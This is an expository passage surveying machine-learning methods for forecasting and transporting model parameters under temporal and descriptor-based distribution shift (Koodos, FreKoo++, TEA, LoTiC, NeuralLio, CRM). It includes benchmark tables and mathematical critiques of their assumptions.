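Data often arrive at irregular times, for instance after elections, disasters or visits to a doctor. Cai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization*, therefore treat the model's parameters θ as a point that moves continuously. They assume that P(Y|X) changes without jumps and describe the motion of θ by a differential equation. In the original parameters this equation may be very complicated. Their method, Koodos, uses an encoder φ to translate the parameters into a smaller set of coordinates in which the motion is approximately linear:

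dφ(θ)/dt = K φ(θ),

where K is a matrix that the method learns. The idea comes from Koopman theory, which shows that non-linear motion can become linear when described by suitable functions of the state.

The turning line from the earlier example illustrates this. If the line has slope m = tan φ and its angle φ grows at a constant rate ω, the slope follows the non-linear equation dm/dt = ω(1 + m²) and becomes infinite when the line is vertical. The pair (cos φ, sin φ) describes the same line but follows a linear equation, with

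K = ω × (0, −1; 1, 0).

But a developer who knows only the slopes would have to discover this pair, and the encoder is meant to find such coordinates from data.

Once the motion follows a linear differential equation, it is easy to extrapolate. Suppose a single coordinate has the values 8, 4 and 1 at times 0, 1 and 3. These values fit dz/dt = Kz with K = −0.69, so the coordinate halves in every unit of time. It will be 0.5 at time 4 and 0.35 at time 4.5. The unequal gaps between the times cause no difficulty. A straight line through the last two points would give −0.5 at time 4, which has the wrong sign.

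Koodos trains all its parts together. The parameters for each training date must predict that date's labels, a decoder must recover the parameters from the coordinates, and K must move the coordinates from each date to the later ones. The parameters decoded from the moved coordinates must also predict well. For a new date, Koodos starts from the nearest training date, follows the linear equation to the new date and decodes the resulting coordinates into parameters.

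The table compares it with simpler methods on data from irregular dates. Flu risk is scored the same way as mortality above, and higher values are better. The last two rows give mean absolute errors.

| Task | All past data pooled | Latest domain only | DRAIN | Koodos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating crescents, error | 13.5% | 55.7% | 53.2% | 2.8% |
| Rotating digits, error | 6.6% | 74.2% | 59.1% | 4.6% |
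| Flu risk from tweets | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Strength of tropical cyclones | 18.7 | 22.3 | 23.6 | 16.4 |
| House prices | 19.9 | 20.6 | 9.8 | 9.0 |

The crescents turned by 18° per second, so they made almost two full turns in the training period of about 35 seconds. The test angles had already occurred in training, and the difficulty was predicting when each would return. This explains why pooling all the data did much better than using the latest domain. The lead over the best competitor was smaller on the natural datasets, where CIDA had an error of 17.0 on cyclones and a general method for learning differential equations scored 0.64 on flu risk.

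TKNets, an earlier method, also uses Koopman theory but applies it to the data's features instead of the model's parameters. It learns a transition from one domain to the next. Its error on the irregularly sampled crescents was 39.6%.

### Growth, decay and cycles

The eigenvalues of K determine how the model behaves far in the future. An eigenvalue σ + iω describes a component that oscillates at frequency ω and grows or shrinks at rate σ. If σ is 0.05 per second, the component grows almost sixfold in 35 seconds and 70-fold in 85 seconds. A small positive σ may therefore ruin a distant forecast even if it hardly affects the fit to the training data.

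This happened to Koodos on the rotating crescents. Some eigenvalues had positive real parts, and the predicted parameters left their spiral path when Cai and colleagues extended the forecast to 35 seconds. They then wrote K as B − Bᵀ, whose eigenvalues have no real part, so every component oscillates forever. With this constraint, performance did not degrade even after 85 seconds, but the developer has to know in advance that the drift is periodic.

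Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FreKoo++*, address the related problem that a sequence of fitted models contains noise as well as drift. Each domain has limited data and its own peculiarities, and a flexible forecaster may extrapolate this noise too. Their 2025 method, FreKoo, uses a Fourier transform to split each parameter's history into frequencies. It keeps the frequencies with the most energy, which usually represent slow trends and cycles, and extrapolates them with a Koopman matrix. It smooths the rest. The Fourier transform requires equally spaced dates, and the developer has to choose how much energy to keep.

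FreKoo++ removes both restrictions by writing the encoded parameters directly as a sum of components:

z(t) = Re Σ aₖ exp(λₖt), with λₖ = σₖ + iωₖ.

FreKoo++ learns the amplitudes aₖ, the eigenvalues λₖ and a weight that marks each component as lasting or transient. Slow components that hardly decay get a high weight. For a future date, the method continues the lasting part and holds the transient part at its last value. The same formula covers trends, where ωₖ = 0, and cycles, where ωₖ ≠ 0. Training penalises positive growth rates in the lasting components.

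Yu and colleagues prove that if no component grows, the error in the lasting part increases at most linearly with the length of the forecast. For example, if the method estimates a rotation as 17.5° per second instead of 18°, the forecast is off by 0.5° after one second and 7.5° after 15. If components can grow, the bound increases exponentially, which is why the penalty on growth matters. In practice, its effect was modest. Removing it raised the error on irregularly sampled crescents from 1.3% to 2.5% and hardly changed the results for cyclones. Forbidding decay as well as growth raised the error on the crescents to 9.7%, so a purely periodic form is not always safe, even for a rotation.

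On the irregular datasets above, FreKoo++ was only slightly better than Koodos, with 0.72 on flu risk, 16.0 on cyclones and 8.8 on house prices. Datasets with equally spaced dates allow a comparison of all the methods. The first two rows give error rates in per cent, and the last two give mean absolute errors.

| Task | All past data pooled | Latest domain only | GI | DRAIN | Koodos | FreKoo | FreKoo++ |
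|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity of online news | 33.8 | 36.0 | 36.4 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 32.3 | 31.1 |
| Electricity demand | 23.0 | 25.8 | 16.9 | 12.7 | – | 9.2 | 10.1 |
| House prices | 11.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| Energy use of appliances | 10.2 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

The gains are largest for electricity and appliances, where the best methods more than halve the error of a model trained on the latest domain. Daily and seasonal cycles probably make this drift unusually predictable. News popularity seems to have little usable pattern, since GI and DRAIN do worse than simple pooling and the best method improves on pooling by less than 3 points.

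### Forecasting pretrained models

The networks in these experiments were small. A method that forecasts every parameter needs an encoder and decoder that handle all of them, which is impractical for a language model. In *Prompting-based Temporal Domain Generalization* (2023), a prompting method with 94,000 parameters predicted about as well as a version of DRAIN with 254 million.

Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, avoid generating parameters altogether. Their method, TEA, first trains one model on all the past data. It then fine-tunes this model on each period in turn, from the latest to the earliest, with a penalty on large changes. This gives one expert per period. The differences between the experts and the original model vary mainly along a few directions, and TEA uses a standard time-series method to forecast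 where the future model will lie along them. Finally it averages the parameters of the experts, with weight

αᵢ ∝ (d_max − dᵢ)^r,

where dᵢ is the distance of expert i from the forecast and d_max is the largest such distance. With r = 1 and distances of 1, 2 and 5, the weights are 57%, 43% and 0%. Since TEA only averages, its parameters cannot move beyond those of its experts, but an error in the forecast also does limited harm.

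Averaged over seven benchmarks, accuracy on later periods was 72.7% for ERM, 74.1% for the expert from the latest period and 75.8% for TEA. TEA's gain over the latest expert ranged from 0.5 points on yearbook photographs to 3.8 points on one collection of dated images. Some of this gain comes from averaging rather than forecasting. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of the training periods, TEA's accuracy on land use fell from 62.5% to 60.9%, only slightly above the latest expert's 60.5%. On average, TEA took a third longer to train than ERM, while GI took twelve times as long as ERM.

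Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, returned to forecasting the parameters themselves, but made the part that changes very small. Their method, LoTiC, builds on LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning large models. LoRA leaves a pretrained weight matrix W unchanged and adds an update ΔW = BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. LoTiC inserts a small square matrix between them:

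ΔW(t) = B · F(t) · A.

B and A stay fixed over time, and only the core F(t) changes. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the inner dimension is 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, while F contains 64. The default core is F(t) = exp(tM), where M is a learned matrix. This solves dF/dt = MF, so the core follows the same kind of linear law as the coordinates in Koodos. Sharing B and A also gives the updates a common set of coordinates, which separately trained LoRA updates lack.

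The experiments covered six benchmarks, eight competing methods and pretrained models with 66 million to 8 billion parameters. LoTiC performed best in 14 of the 15 combinations of benchmark and model. On Rotating 2-Moons, it trained on 15 domains, each rotated 18° from the one before, and predicted the next five. The angles of these five domains were absent from the training data, unlike the test angles in the Koodos experiment. LoTiC's error was below 3% with all three models. With the smallest model, its error was 0.6%, compared with 11.8% for the best competitor, a version of FreKoo applied to LoRA updates. Koodos, adapted in the same way, was accurate one step ahead, but its decision boundary then stopped rotating.

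The gains on natural data varied more. The table gives error rates in per cent for some of the combinations. Incremental fine-tuning means training on each period in order, ending with the latest.

| Task | Pretrained model | ERM | Incremental fine-tuning | TEA | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photographs | DINOv2, 0.3 billion | 12.5 | 10.9 | 13.8 | 6.1 |
| News headlines | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 30.7 | 31.8 | 29.7 | 27.9 |
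| News headlines | LLaMA-3, 8 billion | 19.3 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.0 |
| Research papers | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 53.2 | 54.5 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
| Research papers | LLaMA-3, 8 billion | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 42.6 |

On yearbook photographs, LoTiC's error was 20.5% lower than the best competitor's with one model and 37.8% lower with a larger one. In continuing news articles, its score for overlap with the real text was 14.0% and 16.3% higher than the best competitor's. In classifying headlines with the 8-billion-parameter model, it was only 0.3 points better than ERM, and in classifying research papers it was 0.8 points worse than incremental fine-tuning. Using the larger language model reduced the error on headlines far more than any method did.

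The form of the core also affected accuracy. With the smaller image model, the error on yearbook photographs was 9.3% with the exponential core, 11.5% with a core computed directly from the date and 12.9% with a recurrent one. Incremental fine-tuning had an error of 11.7%, so the date-based core was only slightly better and the recurrent core was worse. LoTiC trains only slightly more parameters than ordinary LoRA. With a 66-million-parameter model, it trained 226,178, compared with 225,026 for LoRA and 466 million for the version of Koodos. Training took 82 seconds, compared with 10 for ERM.

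### When drift is predictable

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, reached a much more sceptical conclusion. They gave each method only the saved models from past periods and the latest data, on the grounds that retraining on all past data is often too expensive. Their tasks included predicting and summarising news, along with four of the Wild-Time datasets. The simplest extrapolation was

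θ_next = θ_latest + α(θ_latest − θ_previous),

where α = 1 repeats the last change in full. It consistently did worse than using the latest model unchanged. Averaging past models did not reliably help either. Multiplying the latest parameters by a number below one improved results on news slightly, but not on the Wild-Time data. No method consistently beat the latest model.

For news summarisation, Madaan and colleagues also chose α using future data, which a real developer would not have. The best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative, so stepping backwards was sometimes better. A poor choice of α was therefore not the main problem.

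A short calculation suggests why. Suppose a parameter really changes by d in every period, and each fitted model estimates it with an independent error of standard deviation s. Extrapolating with step α leaves an expected squared error, relative to the next true value, of

(1 − α)²d² + (1 + 2α + 2α²)s².

The first term is the drift that the step fails to follow, and the second is the noise in the two estimates. Using the latest model (α = 0) gives d² + s², while full extrapolation (α = 1) gives 5s². Full extrapolation is therefore better only if the change per period is more than twice the estimation error. The best step is

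α = (d² − s²)/(d² + 2s²).

This is 0.5 when d = 2s and 0 when d = s. When d = 0.5s it is −0.33, which means averaging the models, with two thirds of the weight on the latest and one third on the one before. So even a perfectly regular trend can be too small to use. The calculation is only a rough guide for neural networks, because models fine-tuned one after another share some of their errors, and different parameters can produce the same predictions.

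Differences in how the data change help to reconcile the conflicting results. The rotating crescents change a lot from one domain to the next and follow an exact law, so extrapolation works very well. Headlines change with unpredictable events, and the benchmark has only four years of training data, so there is little trend to estimate. Methods that reduce noise should do better than those that extrapolate raw parameters. FreKoo++ reduces noise by holding transient components still, TEA by averaging, and LoTiC by estimating a small core from all periods together. These methods had access to all the past data, whereas Madaan and colleagues allowed only saved models, so that study's negative result does not rule these methods out.

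More data within each period reduce the noise but cannot guarantee that a trend will continue. Madaan and colleagues point out that without assumptions about how the data change, the future can be arbitrarily different from the past, and no algorithm can be best for every future. They consider finding reasonable assumptions more important than designing new algorithms. Held-out domains used to test an assumption should be the latest periods and cover as much time as the intended forecast, because a method can be accurate one step ahead and fail soon afterwards.

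Retraining on recent data is often more useful than extrapolating a model forward. In news summarisation, a model trained once in January 2012 had about 30% higher perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, than one updated every month. Extrapolation did not improve on the updated model. When new labels arrive quickly, retraining more often is therefore probably the better choice. Extrapolation is more useful when labels arrive late or retraining is expensive, provided that the drift is as regular as a season or a slow change in fashion.

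## Moving model parameters through a space of several descriptors

Time has one direction, so a forecasting method can start from the latest model and move it forward. Several descriptors give no single order, so there is no latest model to start from. For example, a new region may be wetter than every training region and poorer than half of them. A method has to learn how the right model changes with each descriptor and how those changes combine.

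In the paper that introduced continuous domain generalisation, Cai and colleagues also proposed NeuralLio (Neural Lie Transport Operator), which the first preprint called NeuralLTO. It moves the parameters of a model for a known domain to the descriptor of an unseen one. They justify the method with a theorem about the set of all good models and a particular way of moving within that set.

### The parameter manifold

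A manifold is a set that looks like ordinary flat space up close. The Earth's surface is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space, because two numbers, latitude and longitude, specify any position on it. A model with D parameters is a point in a D-dimensional space. The theorem is that if d independent factors determine how the domains differ, the optimal parameters for all the domains form a d-dimensional manifold in that space.

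The turning line gives a small example if it can also shift sideways. Let the positive points be those for which

−sin φ · x₁ + cos φ · x₂ > c,

so that a domain has two descriptors, the angle φ and the offset c. The model has three parameters, (−sin φ, cos φ, c). The first two always lie on a circle of radius 1, and adding c turns the circle into the surface of a tube. The good models therefore form a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. For a network with 10,000 parameters and three factors, the surface would have only three dimensions out of 10,000, which greatly narrows the search for a new model.

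The proof treats the optimal parameters as a function θ(z) of the descriptor and argues that this function has three properties:

- It is smooth. The relation of labels to inputs varies smoothly with z, so the best predictor and its parameters do too.
- It is one-to-one. Different descriptors mean different distributions, which require different parameters.
- It has full rank. A small step in any direction of descriptor space changes the parameters, and steps in d independent directions change them in d independent ways.

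On the tube, a small change in φ moves the parameters in the direction (−cos φ, −sin φ, 0), and a small change in c moves them in the direction (0, 0, 1). These directions are never parallel, so the rank is 2 everywhere. A map with all three properties takes a d-dimensional region of descriptors into parameter space without reducing its dimension. Cai and colleagues conclude that the result is an embedded submanifold, so models close together in parameter space are also close together along the surface.

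The last two properties require good descriptors. If a descriptor has no effect on the labelling rule, changing it does not change the parameters, and the surface has fewer than d dimensions. If an important factor is missing, two domains with the same descriptor may need different models, in which case θ(z) is not a function. In their slides for the NeurIPS conference, Cai and colleagues therefore state the theorem for a theoretical descriptor space that represents every factor completely and without redundancy. The descriptors available to a developer are "observable projections" of that space. The theorem is easier to defend in this form, but it no longer applies directly to recorded rainfall or income. To account for this difference, NeuralLio adds gates that weaken irrelevant descriptors and moves models only within local regions.

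### Many parameters for the same predictor

The weakest step in the proof is the one from smoothly changing predictions to smoothly changing parameters. Let F(θ) be the list of a model's outputs on some fixed inputs. By the chain rule,

dF/dz = J · dθ/dz,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the columns of J are independent, the change in the outputs determines the change in the parameters. In a neural network they usually are not, because some changes to the parameters leave every output the same. For example, many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Doubling the weights into such a unit, including its threshold, and halving the weights out of it has no effect on the predictions.

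Even the turning line has this problem. Multiplying its coefficients by 10 gives the same line, so fitting a line separately in each domain may give coefficients of very different sizes. Earlier, mixing three parts of the line at 20° with one part of the line at 40° gave almost exactly the right line for 25°. If the coefficients at 40° are ten times larger, the same mixture gives a line at 35.4°, which misclassifies 5.8% of the points.

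Networks also have separate copies of each solution, because the order of the units in a layer makes no difference to the output. A layer of 50 units has about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orderings. A network with two units shows what can go wrong. It computes the distance |x − z| as

max(0, x − z) + max(0, z − x).

Swapping the two units gives a network with different parameters that computes the same function. Averaging the parameters of the two networks gives input weights and thresholds of zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every x.

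Domain z therefore has more than one optimal parameter setting, and the set of all optima could have many more than d dimensions. In their later work on LoTiC, Cai and colleagues similarly observe that large models have broad sets of near-optimal solutions, so updates trained separately for each period can be scattered arbitrarily, which leaves a forecast underdetermined. They present the low-dimensional manifold as an assumption about coherent change and do not claim to derive it from smoothness.

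A weaker theorem can be proved by following one solution as z changes. Let g(θ, z) be the gradient of the risk with respect to the parameters, which is zero at an optimum, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives. If H is invertible at the optimum, the implicit function theorem gives a unique smooth path of solutions nearby, with

dθ/dz = −H⁻¹ · ∂g/∂z.

Adding a small penalty on large weights can help make H invertible, because it selects one scale for each unit. The reordered copies cause no problems as long as the method uses only one of them.

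This result is only local, and the best solution overall may still jump. Suppose the risk of a model with one parameter is

(θ² − 1)² + 0.1zθ

plus a constant. When z is slightly negative, the best θ is close to 1, and when z is slightly positive, it is close to −1. The risk of each fixed θ changes very little in between. The best predictor of wages switched in a similar way in the earnings data. A method that follows one solution through such a switch ends up with a slightly worse model, which may be acceptable.

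### A curve that touches itself

The proof has a smaller gap at its end, since a smooth, one-to-one map of full rank need not be an embedding. Consider the curve

θ(t) = (sin 2t, sin t), for t strictly between −π and π.

No two values of t give the same point, and the point never stops moving as t changes, but the curve it traces is a figure of eight. The curve passes through the centre at t = 0, and both ends approach the centre without reaching it. At the centre the curve looks like a cross, so it is not a manifold in the sense of the theorem. Models for t = 0 and t = 3.1 have almost the same parameters, although their descriptors are far apart.

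This gap closes if the descriptors fill a closed and bounded range and the map is one-to-one on all of it, including the edges, because the map is then an embedding. The figure of eight doesn't meet this condition, since including the edges would send t = −π, 0 and π to the same point. Real descriptors such as rainfall have a bounded range, so the gap probably matters less in practice than the fact that the parameters are not unique.

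A corrected theorem would still help little with prediction, because knowing that the correct models form a curve is not enough to identify that curve. Infinitely many smooth curves pass through the ten training lines of the earlier example, and most of them leave the circle of correct models between one training line and the next. NeuralLio's predictions therefore depend on how it moves from one model to another.

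### The transport operator

The operator works in three steps. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the parameters θ(zᵢ) of a known domain into a vector u(zᵢ), called the state below. The operator multiplies the state by a matrix exponential that depends on the difference between the two descriptors. A decoder turns the result back into parameters. With a single descriptor, the middle step is

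u(z*) = exp((z* − zᵢ) · V(zᵢ)) · u(zᵢ).

The matrix V(zᵢ), called the generator, describes how the state starts to change as the descriptor moves away from zᵢ. The method learns this matrix from data. When there are several descriptors, the difference in each one scales its contribution to the change in the state.

The exponential of a matrix A is defined by the same series as that of a number:

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

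where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. It is also the limit of applying the small change I + A/n to a vector n times in a row, much as continuous compounding is the limit of adding interest ever more often. If A is (0, −1; 1, 0) multiplied by an angle, each small change nudges the vector sideways, and the total effect is a rotation by that angle.

When time is the only descriptor and the generator is constant, this is the same linear law as in Koodos, Cai and colleagues' method for irregular dates. Koodos describes how a model moves with an ordinary differential equation, which has one independent variable. Several descriptors would require a partial differential equation, but according to the slides, nobody has a formula for the one that governs how the data vary. NeuralLio uses Lie group theory instead.

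A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, including the operation of doing nothing. In a Lie group the operations also form a manifold, so they can vary smoothly. Rotations of the plane are a standard example: turning by 20° and then by 30° is the same as turning by 50°, turning by −20° undoes a turn of 20°, and turning by 0° does nothing. Matrix exponentials have the corresponding properties:

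- exp(0) = I
- exp(−A) undoes exp(A)
- exp(sA) · exp(tA) = exp((s + t)A)

These are reasonable requirements for moving between domains. A move of length zero should leave the model unchanged, a move there and back should return the original model, and a detour through a third domain should not change the result. However, the manifold theorem does not imply that moves between models have this structure. The slides add the group separately, so it is a further assumption about the data.

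Training is joint and has the same aims as in Koodos, but the operator moves parameters between training domains with different descriptors instead of from earlier dates to later ones. For an unseen domain, NeuralLio takes the parameters of the training domain with the nearest descriptor, moves them once and uses the result without retraining. This resembles Ousherovitch and Wang's way of correcting an anchor by a shift, but NeuralLio corrects a model's parameters and needs no labelled points from the target.

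Joint training also eases the problem of non-unique parameters. Networks fitted separately to each domain can have their units in different orders. In joint training, a reordered network would be hard to reach from its neighbours, so the loss is lower for solutions that fit together, although training may not find them.

### When a detour changes the model

The exponentials have the group properties only if the generator stays the same. In NeuralLio the generator depends on the starting point, so moving in two steps can give a different result from moving directly. Suppose the state is a single number and V(z) = z. Moving from 0 to 1 multiplies the state by exp(1 × 0) = 1, and moving on from 1 to 2 multiplies it by exp(1 × 1) = e, or about 2.7. Moving directly from 0 to 2 multiplies it by exp(2 × 0) = 1. Going from 0 to 1 and back does not restore the state either, because moving back multiplies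 it by exp(−1 × 1), or about 0.37.

The discrepancy arises because the operator uses the generator at the starting point for the whole move. If the state followed the local generator at every point, it would obey du/dz = zu and grow as exp(z²/2). A direct move over a distance s gives exp(−s²/2) times the correct value, whatever the starting point. The result is 12% too low for a distance of 0.5, 39% too low for a distance of 1 and 86% too low for a distance of 2. Many short moves would be more accurate than one long one. Twenty moves of 0.1 from 0 to 2 multiply the state by 6.7, compared with the correct 7.4.

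Training can correct some of this, because it rewards direct moves that arrive at the right model, but adjusting the generator alone is not always enough. In the example, the correct states at 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 1.65 and 7.39. No single value of V(0) can produce both direct moves from 0, because the move to 1 requires V(0) = 0.5 and the move to 2 requires V(0) = 1.

The encoder can remove the conflict by choosing other coordinates, such as the pair (1, z) for the domain with descriptor z. The constant generator (0, 0; 1, 0) then moves (1, z) to (1, z + s) for any distance s, and chained moves agree exactly with direct ones. Such coordinates are available whenever θ(z) is one-to-one, because the parameters then determine z. But with these coordinates, the decoder would have to turn z into a full set of parameters, as a hypernetwork does, and the group structure would contribute nothing. The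 structure is useful only if training finds coordinates in which the models change in a simple way.

With several descriptors, the order of the moves can matter even when the generators are constant. Turning the point (1, 0) by 90° gives (0, 1), and doubling its horizontal coordinate then has no effect. Doubling first gives (2, 0), and turning that by 90° gives (0, 2). So "turned by 90° and stretched by a factor of 2" describes two different domains unless the order is specified. With a constant generator for each descriptor, all routes to a domain lead to the same model only if the generators commute, which means that applying them in either order gives the same result.

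A generator that depends on the starting point can help here. If every image is stretched first and then turned, a further stretch has to act horizontally on an upright image but vertically on one turned by 90°, so the generator for stretching must depend on the angle. Different routes lead to the same result only if this dependence follows a particular pattern, which NeuralLio has to learn.

*Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) offers one way to encourage this. It studies parameter changes that leave a network's loss the same, and proves that a learned transformation has a small composition error (the mismatch between chained and direct moves) under three conditions. The transformation must change almost nothing when it is supposed to do nothing, it must move the parameters almost as the local generator specifies at every point along both routes, and small errors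 must not grow too fast along the way. The example above violates the second condition, because the direct move from 0 keeps the state constant while the generator at z = 2 specifies growth at a rate of 2. The paper penalises such deviations during training. A similar penalty might suit NeuralLio, which checks only the end points of its moves between training domains.

NeuralLio predicts with a single move from the nearest domain, so it never chains moves. If the moves are inconsistent, however, two neighbouring training domains may lead to different models for the same target, and the predictions can then change abruptly where one domain replaces the other as the nearest. Errors like those in the example also grow with the length of the move, so the method should work best when training domains are close together.

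### Results on six datasets

Cai and colleagues tested NeuralLio on two artificial and four natural datasets. The artificial ones are interlocking crescents (2-Moons) and handwritten digits (MNIST), in which each domain is a different combination of rotation, colour shift and occlusion. The natural ones are satellite images from fMoW, scientific documents from arXiv, yearbook photographs and traffic measurements. The table gives error rates in per cent, except for traffic, where it gives the mean absolute error. The last column compares NeuralLio with the best other method on each dataset.

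| Dataset | ERM | Best other method | NeuralLio | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-Moons | 34.7 | 13.1 | 3.2 | 76% |
| MNIST | 31.8 | 26.3 | 9.5 | 64% |
| Satellite images | 37.1 | 36.7 | 35.9 | 2% |
| Scientific documents | 35.6 | 35.3 | 34.7 | 2% |
| Yearbook photographs | 8.6 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 27% |
| Traffic | 16.4 | 15.9 | 15.1 | 5% |

NeuralLio has the lowest error on all six, but the size of the gain varies widely. Its accuracy is 0.8 percentage points higher than the next-best method's on satellite images and 0.6 points higher on scientific documents. Its gain over ERM on satellite images is 1.2 points, whereas the land-use classifier in WILDS lost about 16 points to the shift in its worst region.

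The artificial datasets suit the method. Their descriptors are exact and complete, as the manifold theorem requires, because the experimenters created the domains. The changes between domains also follow fixed rules. Rotation and scaling are matrix exponentials, so an operator built from exponentials has an advantage where domains differ by these transformations.

For the crescents, the labelling rule probably matters most. When the crescents move, a point that belonged to one can end up belonging to the other, so the same input can have different labels in different domains. In the framework of Zhu and colleagues, pooling the data amounts to fitting a model to an "average" domain. A larger network trained on the pooled data would not help much, because the labels would still conflict.

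The digits are different, since a rotated or partly covered 4 is still a 4. Apart from a few confusions, such as between 6 and 9, one sufficiently powerful network could recognise the digits in every domain. ERM's high error is therefore probably due in part to the small networks in these experiments. A small network has to spread its capacity over all the angles, colours and coverings, while NeuralLio gives each domain its own network. If so, NeuralLio's advantage should shrink as ERM's network grows. A fair test would give ERM as many parameters as NeuralLio uses in total, including its encoder, generator and decoder.

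The low gains on satellite images and documents may have two causes. One labelling rule may work nearly everywhere, since airports, for example, look similar in most regions, and descriptors can then improve accuracy only slightly. The recorded descriptors may also miss much of what distinguishes the domains. The scores cannot separate these explanations, because under either one a method with descriptors would do only slightly better than ERM.

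On yearbook photographs, the exception among the natural datasets, NeuralLio made 44% fewer errors than ERM, perhaps because hairstyles and clothes changed steadily and altered what a given look implies about gender. The experiment follows the earlier one with Koodos, whereas LoTiC's 6.1% error comes from the Wild-Time version of the data, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

Larger pretrained models may be a more effective way to reduce errors on data such as documents. In the LoTiC experiments, a larger language model lowered ERM's error on research papers by nearly ten points. NeuralLio's gain over ERM on documents was only 0.9 points, although that was a different test. Nobody has yet shown whether NeuralLio's gains on natural data would persist when it is added to a strong pretrained model.

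### What the exponential contributes

Cai and colleagues also changed the operator to see which parts matter. On the crescents, replacing it with a plain neural network raised the error from 3.2% to 13.3%, close to the 13.1% of the best other method. A network without group structure therefore achieves about two thirds of NeuralLio's gain over ERM, and the structure accounts for the remaining third.

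Removing the exponential raised the error to 34.8%, within a tenth of a point of ERM's. Surprisingly, this did more harm than replacing the whole operator. This may be partly because an exponential leaves the state unchanged when the descriptors are equal, and changes it only slightly when they are close. Without it, even a short move may damage the model. The comparison with the plain network better measures what the algebra adds, because the plain network is a working alternative to the operator.

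The method works well on data that suit it, despite the gaps in the proof and the mismatch between chained and direct moves. A strong preference for simple, reversible changes can help even if the models do not form an exact manifold and the operator is not an exact group. But the evidence that it helps is strongest on the crescents, where simple geometric changes are most plausible.

### Size, records and successors

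Like the forecasting methods that generate every parameter, NeuralLio is impractical for very large models. An encoder first layer with 1,000 units needs 10 million weights for a model with 10,000 parameters, and a trillion for a model with a billion. In the LoTiC paper, Cai and colleagues also warn that generating all of a model's weights directly may damage the abilities it gained in pretraining.

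The method also requires a descriptor for every training domain. *Language-Induced Priors for Domain Adaptation* (2026) argues that engineers often lack these because, although they have detailed records of the system they work on now, their older datasets date from before anyone kept such records. The paper makes the same objection to D3G and to Zhu and colleagues' use of domain descriptions. A developer can often look up the rainfall for old satellite images, but can't recover the load on a machine if no one measured it at the time.

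All the scores above come from the team that developed NeuralLio, and no independent group appears to have published a test of it. Even LoTiC, by an overlapping team, was compared with eight other methods but not with NeuralLio. LoTiC is still the closest thing to a successor, and its small core avoids the oversized encoder. One version computes the core directly from time "or other descriptors", so in principle it could take rainfall, income and location together, but the published experiments vary only time.

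## Entangled factors and imperfect descriptors

A model that uses rainfall, income and location together has to learn the effect of each, and the training domains may not contain enough information for that. Researchers use "entangled" for three difficulties, none of which can be resolved by adding more examples from the same domains. Factors may occur together in all the training domains, one factor may change the effect of another, or each recorded number may mix several underlying factors.

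The turning line can illustrate all three if two factors, a and b, determine its angle. As before, a line that is off by Δ degrees misclassifies Δ/180 of the points.

### Factors that occur together

Let the true angle be 30a + 30b degrees, and suppose that a = b in every training domain, as if wetter regions were always richer too. The rules 60a, 60b and 30a + 30b then fit the training data equally well. In a new domain with a = 1 and b = 0, the correct angle is 30°, but 60a gives 60° and 60b gives 0°, so each misclassifies 16.7% of the points. Any rule of the form ca + (60 − c)b also fits the training data, and it predicts an angle of c degrees in the new domain, where c can be any number. Holding out some of the training domains would not reveal the problem, because a = b in those as well.

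One domain with different values of a and b is enough to determine c if the developer knows its line exactly. If the line is estimated imperfectly, a larger difference between a and b makes the estimate of c more accurate. If a − b = 0.1 and the estimated angle is off by 1°, c is off by 10° and the prediction for a = 1, b = 0 misclassifies 5.6% of the points. If a − b = 1, the same 1° error leads to only 0.6% of the points being misclassified. Developers who can choose where to collect data should therefore look for regions that clearly break the usual pattern, such as dry, rich ones.

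When such data are scarce, synthetic data can sometimes replace them. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compared 19 methods by training more than 85,000 models on images with attributes such as shape and colour. In one set of experiments, two attributes were correlated in most of the training images but independent in the test images. CycleGAN gave the most consistent improvement. This network learns to change one attribute of an image without changing the others, so it can generate the rare combinations. Pretraining also helped consistently, but no method was best for every dataset and type of shift.

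These experiments included some training images that did not follow the correlation. If wet regions were always rich, a network that learned to make a region look drier would probably make it look poorer too.

### Factors that change each other's effect

Now let the true angle be 30a + 30b + 20ab, and suppose that at least one factor is zero in every training domain. The 20ab term is then always zero, so the rule 30a + 30b fits the training domains perfectly. At a = b = 1, the correct angle is 80° but the rule gives 60°, which misclassifies 11.1% of the points. The developer has never seen the two factors act together, although they are not correlated in the way they were before. Predicting their joint effect requires either domains where both are present or an assumption about how they combine.

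The simplest assumption is that the effects add up. Yang and Hospedales made it for the weights of a model when they predicted traffic on weekend nights from the other three combinations. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, make it for the data instead. They describe each example by m categorical attributes z₁, …, zₘ, one of which is the label, and assume that

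p(x|z) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − Eₘ(x, zₘ)) / Z(z).

Each energy Eᵢ measures how badly the input x fits one attribute value, and Z(z) makes the probabilities sum to one. In their running example, the images show waterbirds or landbirds against water or land, and the training data contain no waterbirds on land. The total energy for this missing group follows from the other three:

E(waterbird, land) = E(landbird, land) − E(landbird, water) + E(waterbird, water).

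The CRM method first trains a classifier to recognise the bird and the background together. The score for each pair is the sum of a score for the bird, a score for the background and a correction for that pair. Training cannot provide the correction for a pair missing from the training images, so CRM calculates it from the other scores on those images. It then usually treats all pairs as equally common.

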